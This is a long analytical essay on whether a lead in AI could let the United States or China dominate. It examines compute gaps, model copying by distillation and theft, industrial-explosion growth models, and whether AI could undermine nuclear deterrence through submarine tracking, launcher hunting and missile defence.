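Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the usual unit of comparison. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and even the top is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, by which time the American sites will have grown too. China has plenty of electricity, so the main obstacle is chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and they are weaker. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's total output of computing power to be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

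More computing power lets a country run more copies of an AI and more experiments. But research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack thinks a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The benefit also depends on how a country divides its chips. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power split equally among six companies, and China has one unit. Each American company has 1.5 units, so a Chinese national project that pooled everything would have two-thirds as much as each of them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses similar reasoning to explain why its scenario gives the United States five times China's computing power but a lead of only three to six months.

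It is also unclear how much a nine-fold advantage would be worth in weapons research. If the United States could run Amodei's 100 million AI geniuses, China could run 11 million with an equally good model. That is still a vast number of weapons scientists, and both countries might have far more ideas than they could test. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei never explains how a small lead in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and engineering talent also matter. A seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of ordinary progress if every stage of weapons development ran ten times faster, but only ten months if just the design stage ran faster, as in the missile example.

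### How rivals catch up

China's progress comes partly from its own work and partly from American technology. In *["How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question]*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the two. On the American side, they count smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return home, and the help Chinese engineers get from American models.

Published research is the easiest source for rivals to copy. In 2017, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone could use it. Chinese laboratories publish their ideas too. DeepSeek has published a way for models to handle long texts with less computing, and another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, has adopted it, according to Chan's written testimony to a committee of the U.S. Congress. Many companies also release the models themselves. Epoch AI finds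 that the best models anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so even a country with no AI industry can get fairly recent AI.

A more controversial method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that a rival can copy the models behind American military systems this way without breaking into anything. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable model for $600. But the Stanford team started from a model that Meta had already trained, at a cost Elbaum puts at $82,000, so distillation is cheap only for someone who already has a decent model.

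Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, and attributes more than 28 million of them to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, repeats these figures but warns that nobody outside the company has verified them. It also says that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from good Chinese engineering. On Epoch AI's index of model ability, the gap between US and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025, a pattern that distillation alone would not obviously produce.

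Copying a model by collecting its answers works only for abilities that appear in those answers. American companies restrict how much their public models help with hacking, which could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at web design. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's results support the allegations against Moonshot, though the company may have put less effort into hacking. If the United States kept its best weapons-research AI on secret networks, China would have no answers to collect. Elbaum recommends a milder version, giving the Pentagon exclusive use of some new models before their public release.

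China would then have to steal the model. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit on a few hard drives, so one successful theft could erase a lead that took years to build. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while such thefts remain possible, and cites a 2024 RAND study to show that AI companies were not on track to stop a determined state. A thief would still need chips to run the model, so theft could close the gap in quality within days but leave the nine-fold gap in quantity.

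The traditional way to copy a weapon is to get hold of one. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one apart and copied it piece by piece, and the first copy flew in May 1947. A drone that crashes in enemy territory is much easier to copy than a bomber. Its software may be harder to copy, especially if the drone can erase it.

How long a leader's advantage lasts depends on when a rival discovers the new weapon and how fast it can build it, as well as how long it takes to copy the design. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to build enough of the weapon to use it decisively. The rival discovers the weapon after 12 months, needs six to copy the design, and takes another 24 to build as many. The leader is ready in month 24 and the rival in month 42, so the advantage lasts 18 months. If the rival's factories work twice as fast,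 it is ready in month 30, and the advantage lasts only six months. Complete secrecy until month 24 would add a year to the advantage in either case.

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for about four years. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its own in August 1949. At the end of 1947, the United States still had no more than a few dozen bombs, and it spent much of the four years building the arsenal it would have needed to exploit its lead.

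### Who can use an invention

Armed forces often fail to exploit a weapon even when they know how it works. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a country adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces must change to use it. The cost depends partly on how far the country can rely on cheap civilian technology. The armed forces may have to change their recruitment, training, promotions and idea of their main task, which is hardest for old organisations that define their task narrowly and rarely experiment.

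Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise. Britain built the first true carrier in 1918, but its admirals continued to treat carriers mainly as support for battleships. The United States and Japan used them much more effectively, and most other navies never built a serious carrier force. The theory predicts that an innovation will spread most slowly, and give its first user the longest advantage, if it is both expensive and disruptive. A cheap innovation that fits into existing units will spread quickly and give nobody a lasting lead.

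Small drones are cheap, and armies have copied them within months. A whole army of machines would be expensive, and it would threaten the careers of pilots, tank crews and the officers who command them. Horowitz's theory therefore partly supports people who expect a long lead, but it doesn't imply that the inventor would hold that lead. An American laboratory might invent the key system while the Chinese army reorganised around it first, or the reverse. In 2018 Horowitz added that military AI would spread quickly if it came mainly from commercial companies, as it has so far. AI could also make reorganising easier by writing plans and training staff, though it could not make a general accept the plans.

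Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, looks at whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. He argues that spreading them widely through a country affects the balance of power more than inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook everyone by spreading new machine tools through its factories, which it could do because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it made better chips and electronics. Ding argues that it didn't because American businesses were better at putting computers to use.

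If AI follows the same course, the seven-month gap between models is a poor guide to power. The important measure would be how many factories, ports and repair shops use AI well. Segal reports that smaller powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

Ding was explaining economic power, and his cases unfolded over decades, so they don't rule out a quick military victory by a country whose economy had barely changed. Such a country would need weapons it could make in existing factories. Ding's argument also relies on the time it takes to train people. An AI that could do an engineer's work wouldn't need years of college, and thousands of companies could start using the best model in the same week if there were enough chips to run it.

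### A lead that grows by itself

People who expect one country to dominate also reply that the feedback loop of AI improving AI has no historical precedent, so the leader might advance faster than anyone could copy its results.

Whether one country could get far ahead of its rivals depends partly on how fast AI can improve itself. Early writers on superintelligence imagined a program rewriting itself from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks. Pimpale argues that today's models would take months or years because they need long training runs. With fast improvement, the first country to begin might finish before the next one started, whereas at the slower pace several countries would be improving their AI at once, each only a little way behind another.

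But the lead could grow even in the slow case, because a laboratory with more computing power can improve its AI faster. If a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind and needs 12 months of research to get from today's AI to superintelligence, it finishes in month 19. An American laboratory that works 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates, finishes in month 6.3, so its lead grows from seven months to almost 13. The gap would grow further if the American laboratory used its better AI to speed up its research again. Theft of the model's weights could still erase the lead at any point. Segal thinks that if AI can rapidly improve itself, and still needs enormous amounts of money and energy, the middle powers may never catch up.

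Copying might also become too slow to help rivals. Human engineers would need about as long to take apart a captured robot as they do now. If they took two years, and the leader's AI was inventing at ten times the normal pace, their copy would be out of date by the equivalent of 20 years of progress at today's pace. Spying could get harder too, because fewer people would know important secrets.

This argument works best against a country that has no comparable AI. A rival six months behind would use its own AI to study the captured robot, and copying is easier than inventing because the robot shows that the design works. The rival's AI may still be too slow if progress is very fast, but the leader's production delays would help the rival somewhat. If a better design appears every month but a factory needs a year to retool, the leader has to pick one design and build it while 11 newer ones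 exist only on a computer. The rival then has to match the weapons in the field, which may be a year older than the leader's best designs.

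## Robot factories and the economic weight behind an army

In long wars, the number of weapons a country can build has often mattered more than how good its best ones are. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 aircraft, Germany about 40,000 and Japan about 28,000. Germany could not build, fuel and crew enough of its superior Me 262 jets to matter. Output matters less in a short war. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, before British and French industry could make much difference. Higher output also does not guarantee victory in a long war, as the United States found in Vietnam.

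Even the largest countries would need years to build an army of machines in today's factories. The strongest form of the argument for AI conquest therefore assumes an industrial explosion, the very fast growth that would follow if robots and AI could build more robots and factories.

### How fast robots could build more robots

Extra factories are of little use today without extra workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, a country could make its workers along with its machines. Those robots would increase output, which would let the country build still more robots.

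A robot that costs $30,000, replaces a worker earning $30 an hour and runs around the clock would do about $263,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. No such robot exists yet. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a more technical version of the same analysis, puts the price of current humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they are far less capable than people.

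Robots also need steel, electricity and buildings. To estimate how quickly all of these could grow together, Binder used American government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. War planners once funded such tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. For example, if mines, power stations and factories worth $100 billion could make $110 billion of equipment like themselves in a year, while $10 billion wore out, they would double in a year. Binder estimates that a fully automated American economy could also double in about a year, with 2017 production methods and no new inventions.

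Several things could slow this down. The estimates in the table come from Binder and from *Part 1*.

| Limit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Poorer ores | Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc takes two to three times as much equipment, which adds about a week to the doubling time |
| Energy without fossil fuels | Doubling takes closer to two years than one |
| Time to build factories | Doubling takes longer, but still well under two years |
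| People consume half the output | Doubling takes 20 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | Doubling takes just over two years at today's factory hours |

No single limit stops the growth, but several could apply at once. If giving up fossil fuels made the doubling time two years, and consumption then lengthened it by the same proportion as before, it would be more than three years.

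The early years would be slower still, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. This weakens his claim that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. By his own figures, in year six a leader would have four times its original electricity supply and a rival that started two years later would have twice its own, so the leader's advantage would be two to one. It would reach four to one only once both economies were doubling every year.

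People disagree most about chips. A commenter on *Part 1* doubted that money alone could quickly expand such a complex industry, given the long waits for new equipment. The reply was that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. On the central estimate in *Part 1*, an eight-chip server could replace more than 100 workers. At that rate, Huawei's Horinger data centre could replace about 700,000 workers. China has roughly 100 million workers in manufacturing. But nobody knows how much computing it takes to match a human brain. The estimate *Part 1* uses has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so the number for Horinger could be anywhere from 7,000 to 70 million.

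Better methods could also make growth faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a doubling time of four to eight months if builders choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive production, which would suit an economy with abundant robot labour.

### Davidson's model of runaway growth

If two automated economies both double every year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers what would happen if larger economies also grew faster. He describes each country's output with the equation

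Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. This is the solution of dY/dt = kY², which means that the growth rate is kY. An economy that doubles in size therefore also doubles its growth rate. In ordinary exponential growth, dY/dt = gY, and the growth rate g is the same at any size.

Suppose country A starts with an output of 2, country B starts with 1, and k is 0.05. At first, A grows at 10 percent a year and B at 5 percent. By year 5, A's output is 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4, and B's is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33.

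| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grew exponentially at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 2 |

The two economies diverge mostly at the end. In year 9, country A has 92 percent of their combined output. Less than 11 months later, it passes 99 percent. A rival that waited for clear evidence of falling behind might have very little time to respond.

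In year 10 the equation makes A's output infinite, so it must stop applying before then. The outcome depends on where growth stops. If A levels off at 20 in year 9 and B continues along its own curve, B also reaches 20 in year 19. A would be far ahead for most of a decade but would then lose its advantage unless it had already used it. Davidson suggests that A could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country that got there first could take nearly everything.

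With fixed technology, twice as many robots and factories make twice as much, so a larger economy grows no faster than a smaller one. It grows faster only if it also improves its technology faster, for instance because it can run more AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, name this kind of increasing return as one of three main reasons to expect explosive growth. But B may be able to use A's inventions too. If both countries' growth rates depended on their combined output, they would grow equally fast and the ratio would stay at 2. Davidson's result therefore requires most of A's inventions to stay in A.

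### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

The simple model also leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it grew alone while everyone else had the same technology and traded with one another, the others would start with three times its output and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

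He thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar gain would give the United States about 70 percent. But Britain's gain took generations. An alliance would be quicker, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third, but argues that if this happened to every country, the leader would keep its share. An economy that doubled every year would regain the lost output in about 19 months. The leader might also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it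 to get better terms.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone would lose the same share of output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and the others have 40. If the leader loses two thirds of its output and the others lose half of theirs, each side ends up with 20 percent of the original total, and the leader no longer has a majority.

The motors of robots and drones use rare earth magnets. *America Produces Less Than 1% of the Rare Earth Magnets It Needs* (Kool, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a complete Chinese cutoff would put about $6.5 trillion of industrial production outside China at risk. From January 2027, the Pentagon's purchasing rules are meant to keep Chinese magnets out of its equipment. But the Pentagon accounts for less than 0.1 percent of world demand for rare earths, so it could secure its own supply while the factories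 behind an industrial explosion still depended on China.

Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that the problem is smaller for a single country because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

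His answer works better for a country than for an alliance. Suppose the United States has 25 percent of world output and its allies together have 27 percent. Once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, the United States could leave the other allies behind with the help of just one fairly large ally. Japan or Germany might want firm guarantees before joining such a bloc.

Even a bloc with more than half of world output would have to stop others from copying its technology, and Davidson doubts that the United States would do this by default. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and an AI might direct German workers in German factories to build the new robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own country richer. Davidson thinks an American-led bloc might do so in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, or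 a small group might do so after seizing power in a coup.

### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Davidson and *Part 1* both acknowledge that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much. According to *Part 1*, economists typically expect a few extra percentage points at best. In RAND simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, output would then double about every 12 years. That would be a historic boom for a rich country, but a rival would have plenty of time to respond.

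The two sides disagree mainly about whether machines will take over nearly all work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate", which typically leads to faster growth. Binder objects that a well-known forecast, in which AI adds about 1 percent to American output over a decade, effectively assumes that AI never improves beyond its 2023 abilities. He is right that we can learn little about AGI from such a forecast. But capable AI would not automatically bring full automation, and the nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu examine include regulation and production bottlenecks.

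Binder replies that a few human jobs would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This argument works for tasks that most people can learn. If the remaining task were repairing chip-making machines, and only a few thousand people knew how, growth would slow much sooner.

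Robot sales have not exploded yet. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025, a rate at which it would double every eight years. The federation expects annual installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029. If AGI arrives in 2027 and Binder is right, that forecast should be far too low.

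### If America leads in AI and China in factories

Early in this century, the United States made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China made 6 percent, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. Measured by value added, China now makes about 28 percent and the United States about 17, according to World Bank data cited in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). Chinese state media and American hawks both emphasize China's industrial strength. *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a Xinhua commentary, boasts that China is the only country with every type of industry in the United Nations classification. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) warns that China has "surpassed us" in most of the industries most important to the American economy and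 national security.

China's lead in robots is larger. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, against almost 38,500 in the United States. Its metal and machinery industry alone installed 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is twice the American total for all industries. Metal and machinery production would be especially important early in an industrial explosion.

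Comparable figures for military drones are harder to find, but China dominates the commercial market. In late 2025 the U.S. Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year, as many as Ukraine now makes in two days. The Army hoped to buy at least a million within two or three years. The United States has also put tariffs on imported drones. China Daily's *Washington urged to drop tariffs on drones* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called them "unilateral and protectionist". The tariffs may help American drone makers grow, but replacing Chinese suppliers of motors and batteries would take time.

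A lead in AI could make up for fewer factories if it let the United States start the industrial explosion earlier than China. If automated industry doubles every year, a country with half as much industry needs a one-year head start to catch up. The table applies this calculation to four measures of China's advantage. Data on the stock of robots come from the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). Data on advanced industries come from ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026).

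| Measure | China's advantage | Head start needed if industry doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industries | 1.1 to 1 | 2 months | 4 months |
| All manufacturing | 1.6 to 1 | 9 months | 17 months |
| Robots in use | 5 to 1 | 28 months | 56 months |
| Robots installed per year | 9 to 1 | 38 months | 77 months |

The average American lead of seven months in AI models would be enough only on the first measure, which makes the United States look stronger than it is because it includes IT services. A lead of 13 months, which the American advantage in computing power might produce, would also be enough for manufacturing as a whole if industry doubled every year. The comparison assumes that China could start as soon as its AI was good enough, but a shortage of chips might delay it further.

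Allies would help the United States a great deal. The United States, the eurozone and Japan together have about 37 percent of world manufacturing, well ahead of China, even without counting South Korea or Britain. The American-led bloc's share of total output is much larger, but total output includes services such as haircuts and legal advice, which do little to build robots.

At the November 2026 hearing, Moolenaar argued that if the United States invents critical technologies and China manufactures them, China will end up controlling them, according to China Money Network's *Lawmakers Warn China Has Outpaced the U.S. in Critical Manufacturing* (2026). AI might be an exception, because its owner could refuse to let Chinese factories use it. Such a refusal would matter most if running a robot factory required the best AI. If a model seven months older could do the job, China would lose little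 by using its own models.

China might even have the advantage at first. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect the industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human workers, which favours a country that already has many workers and factories. They also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. It might do so by holding down consumption and reinvesting more. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested everything would grow 32-fold in five years, while one that reinvested half would grow eightfold, so the first would end up four times as large if they started level. If it then had four times as many drones, the other side's drones would have to be 16 times as effective to match them under Lanchester's square law.

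A country that put all its robots to work on weapons would slow its own growth, because weapons such as drones cannot build more machines. If industry doubles every year, a country that waits four years before switching to weapons can then build them 16 times as fast as one that switches at once. Until it switches, it has a large economy and few new weapons to defend it, which could tempt a rival to attack before it arms.

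## Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country that automated its industry first might build many times more weapons than its rivals, but it still could not safely conquer a rival that could destroy its cities in return. Much of the argument for AI conquest therefore depends on premise 5, that nuclear weapons would not stop the leading country. A larger economy alone gives a country little power over a nuclear state. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have rarely made it do anything it strongly opposed.

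Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed that example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. They think nuclear deterrence will probably hold. They argue that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. Deterrence is therefore strongest against conquest, which threatens a government's survival.

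In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether deterrence survives AGI matters more than who wins the race to build it. The winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but if AGI breaks it, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states that fear losing their arsenals will take desperate risks to keep them usable.

An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying all the enemy's weapons, by blocking the order to fire them, or by shooting down the missiles after launch. Missile silos are easy to find because they never move, though destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers are much harder to find.

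### How close to perfect a first strike must be

If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher has only about a 37 percent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers, and about a 61 percent chance of destroying all of 50. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a chance of failure of only about 1 in 5,000 for each launcher.

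These odds no longer apply if all 50 launchers depend on one communications network. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of disabling the network for long enough has the same chance of stopping all 50. But if that attack fails, all 50 can fire, whereas a failure against separate launchers usually leaves one or two. The attacker may have a shared weakness too. If one image-recognition program identifies all the launchers, a trick that fools it at one launcher may work at the others. If there is a 10 percent chance that the defender has found such a trick, the attacker's chance of stopping all 50 separate launchers falls from 61 percent to about 54 percent.

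*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how good the odds must be. A first strike pays only if the value of victory exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. Leaving out I, a strike with a 61 percent chance of success pays only if victory is worth about two-thirds as much as the attacker would lose in a retaliation. At 99 percent, victory need be worth only about a hundredth as much. The same paper assumes that whoever gets AGI first will leave its rival no second strike at all, which is exactly what Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute.

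The formula treats retaliation as all or nothing, but specialists disagree about the value of a strike that destroys only some of an enemy's weapons. Most academics think that a small number of surviving weapons is enough to deter. China has about 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave 60. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. How much loss is acceptable is a political judgment, and AI could change it, because a ruler whose factories and army no longer needed people might find the loss of a few cities easier to bear.

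### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly every other electromagnetic signal, so navies mostly find submarines by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are already so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, and they are getting quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier every year.

The attacker also has to follow a submarine continuously. If the attacker loses track of one moving at 10 kilometres an hour, after an hour it could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres, and after ten hours, anywhere in a circle of about 31,000. If one nuclear warhead can destroy a submarine up to 5 kilometres away, the attacker would need at least four warheads to cover the first circle and 400 to cover the second. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that takes the prospect of superintelligence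 seriously, notes that this would be a particular problem for China because it has so few warheads.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, including sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites whose radar picks up a submarine's wake on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, Pimpale (2026) proposes large constellations of radar satellites. Other satellites would use lasers, which in clear weather can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

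The underwater drones may be the weakest part of this plan. They are too small to carry much power, and they have trouble sending reports from under water. The attacker would need huge numbers of them, some in seas where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, build drones that imitate submarines, or keep its real submarines close to home, as Russia and China generally do. These countermeasures would probably take less time than filling the oceans with sensors.

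Stefanick (2025), a specialist on submarine warfare, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, according to Winter-Levy. That is less reassuring if AI can do several decades of research in a few years. There is also a precedent for a temporary advantage, since the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Those submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow seas between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, writes that the United States could eventually track almost all of them. Winter-Levy replies that its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, and each submarine carries so many warheads that missing even one would matter a great deal.

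### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. There are also plenty of photographs for training the software, because China parades its launchers through Beijing.

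An attacker who finds a mobile missile launcher still has to pass on its position and send a weapon, and the launcher may move in the meantime, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can go 20 kilometres in the half hour that a missile takes to fly from the United States to Russia or China. The attacker could use weapons based closer to the launcher or bombard the whole area it could have reached, and AI would help by shrinking that area.

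Many of the countermeasures are cheap. The defender can put netting over roads, build decoys, dig tunnels or drive faster. In a crisis it could also destroy some of the attacker's satellites. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* models how an attacker might combine several kinds of sensor, and finds that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep launchers safe today and that technical countermeasures could do so for some years to come. The recent war with Iran supports this finding, because American officials thought about three-quarters of Iran's mobile launchers had survived 38 days of bombing. However, Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, and an attacker using nuclear weapons could destroy a much larger area around each suspected position.

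A better answer, from Pimpale, is to attack before the launchers leave their bases. Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, where they are easy targets. In a surprise attack, the only weapons in unknown locations would be those on a handful of submarines at sea. A worried government could respond within days by keeping some launchers permanently on the move, but this would increase wear, costs and the risk of accidents.

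### Blocking the order to fire

The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems according to Lalwani, or more than 250 according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. They include radars, satellites, aircraft and underground command posts. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so an attacker who knows exactly where one is may still be unable to destroy it.

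Software is more vulnerable. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, worries that AI could attack the satellites that detect launches or manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. But Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not connected to networks and can work with technology from the 1950s. States can also give their backup systems different software and radio frequencies.

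As with any large cyberattack, the attacker could not safely test its plan on the real target. In this case, the defender might mistake a test for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could test on a copy of the network instead, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network, which is a closely guarded secret.

Even cutting off all communication with a country's nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a cyberattack would mainly delay retaliation. An hour's delay could be decisive if the attacker already knew where every launcher was, but it would be much less useful against a submarine that could stay hidden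 for months.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

A defence against long-range missiles has to detect them, track them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them, all in less than 30 minutes. The United States has 44 interceptors for this, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it would stop about 96 percent of them but would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent, even if the enemy used no decoys.

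Interceptors in space could hit a missile while it is still climbing, before it releases decoys. But they would orbit the Earth, so at any moment most of them would be too far away to hit it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more for a missile that climbs faster. Pimpale suggests about 100,000 interceptors. At the same ratio, that would stop around 60 missiles that climb as slowly as the Hwasong-18, if they were fired together from one place.

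However, the defence would only have to stop the missiles that survived the first strike. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, that each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, and that the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving missile.

| Launchers | Chance that no launcher survives | Chance that no missile gets through the defence |
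|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan workable. Submarines are again the exception, because if one carrying 20 missiles escaped, the same defence would have only a 12 percent chance of stopping them all.

AI could help tell warheads from decoys and make interceptors cheaper and more agile. But it would need good data about the decoys, and an enemy that knew the attacker was watching its missile tests could make the tests misleading. The enemy could also use nuclear weapons that don't fly. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles by itself, and Operation Spiderweb showed how weapons can be smuggled deep into a large country.

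The defence would also take years to build. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. A rival could watch the launches and spend those years building more warheads.

### Whether the defender could adapt in time

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leading state new military abilities faster than other states can respond. He believes the defender usually has the easier task, because it only has to make the attacker doubt that a first strike would work, and it can do that without matching the attacker's technology. The attacker has to solve every problem at once, without a full rehearsal. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president might not believe it,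 and even if he did, he might not risk American cities on a system that nobody could test.

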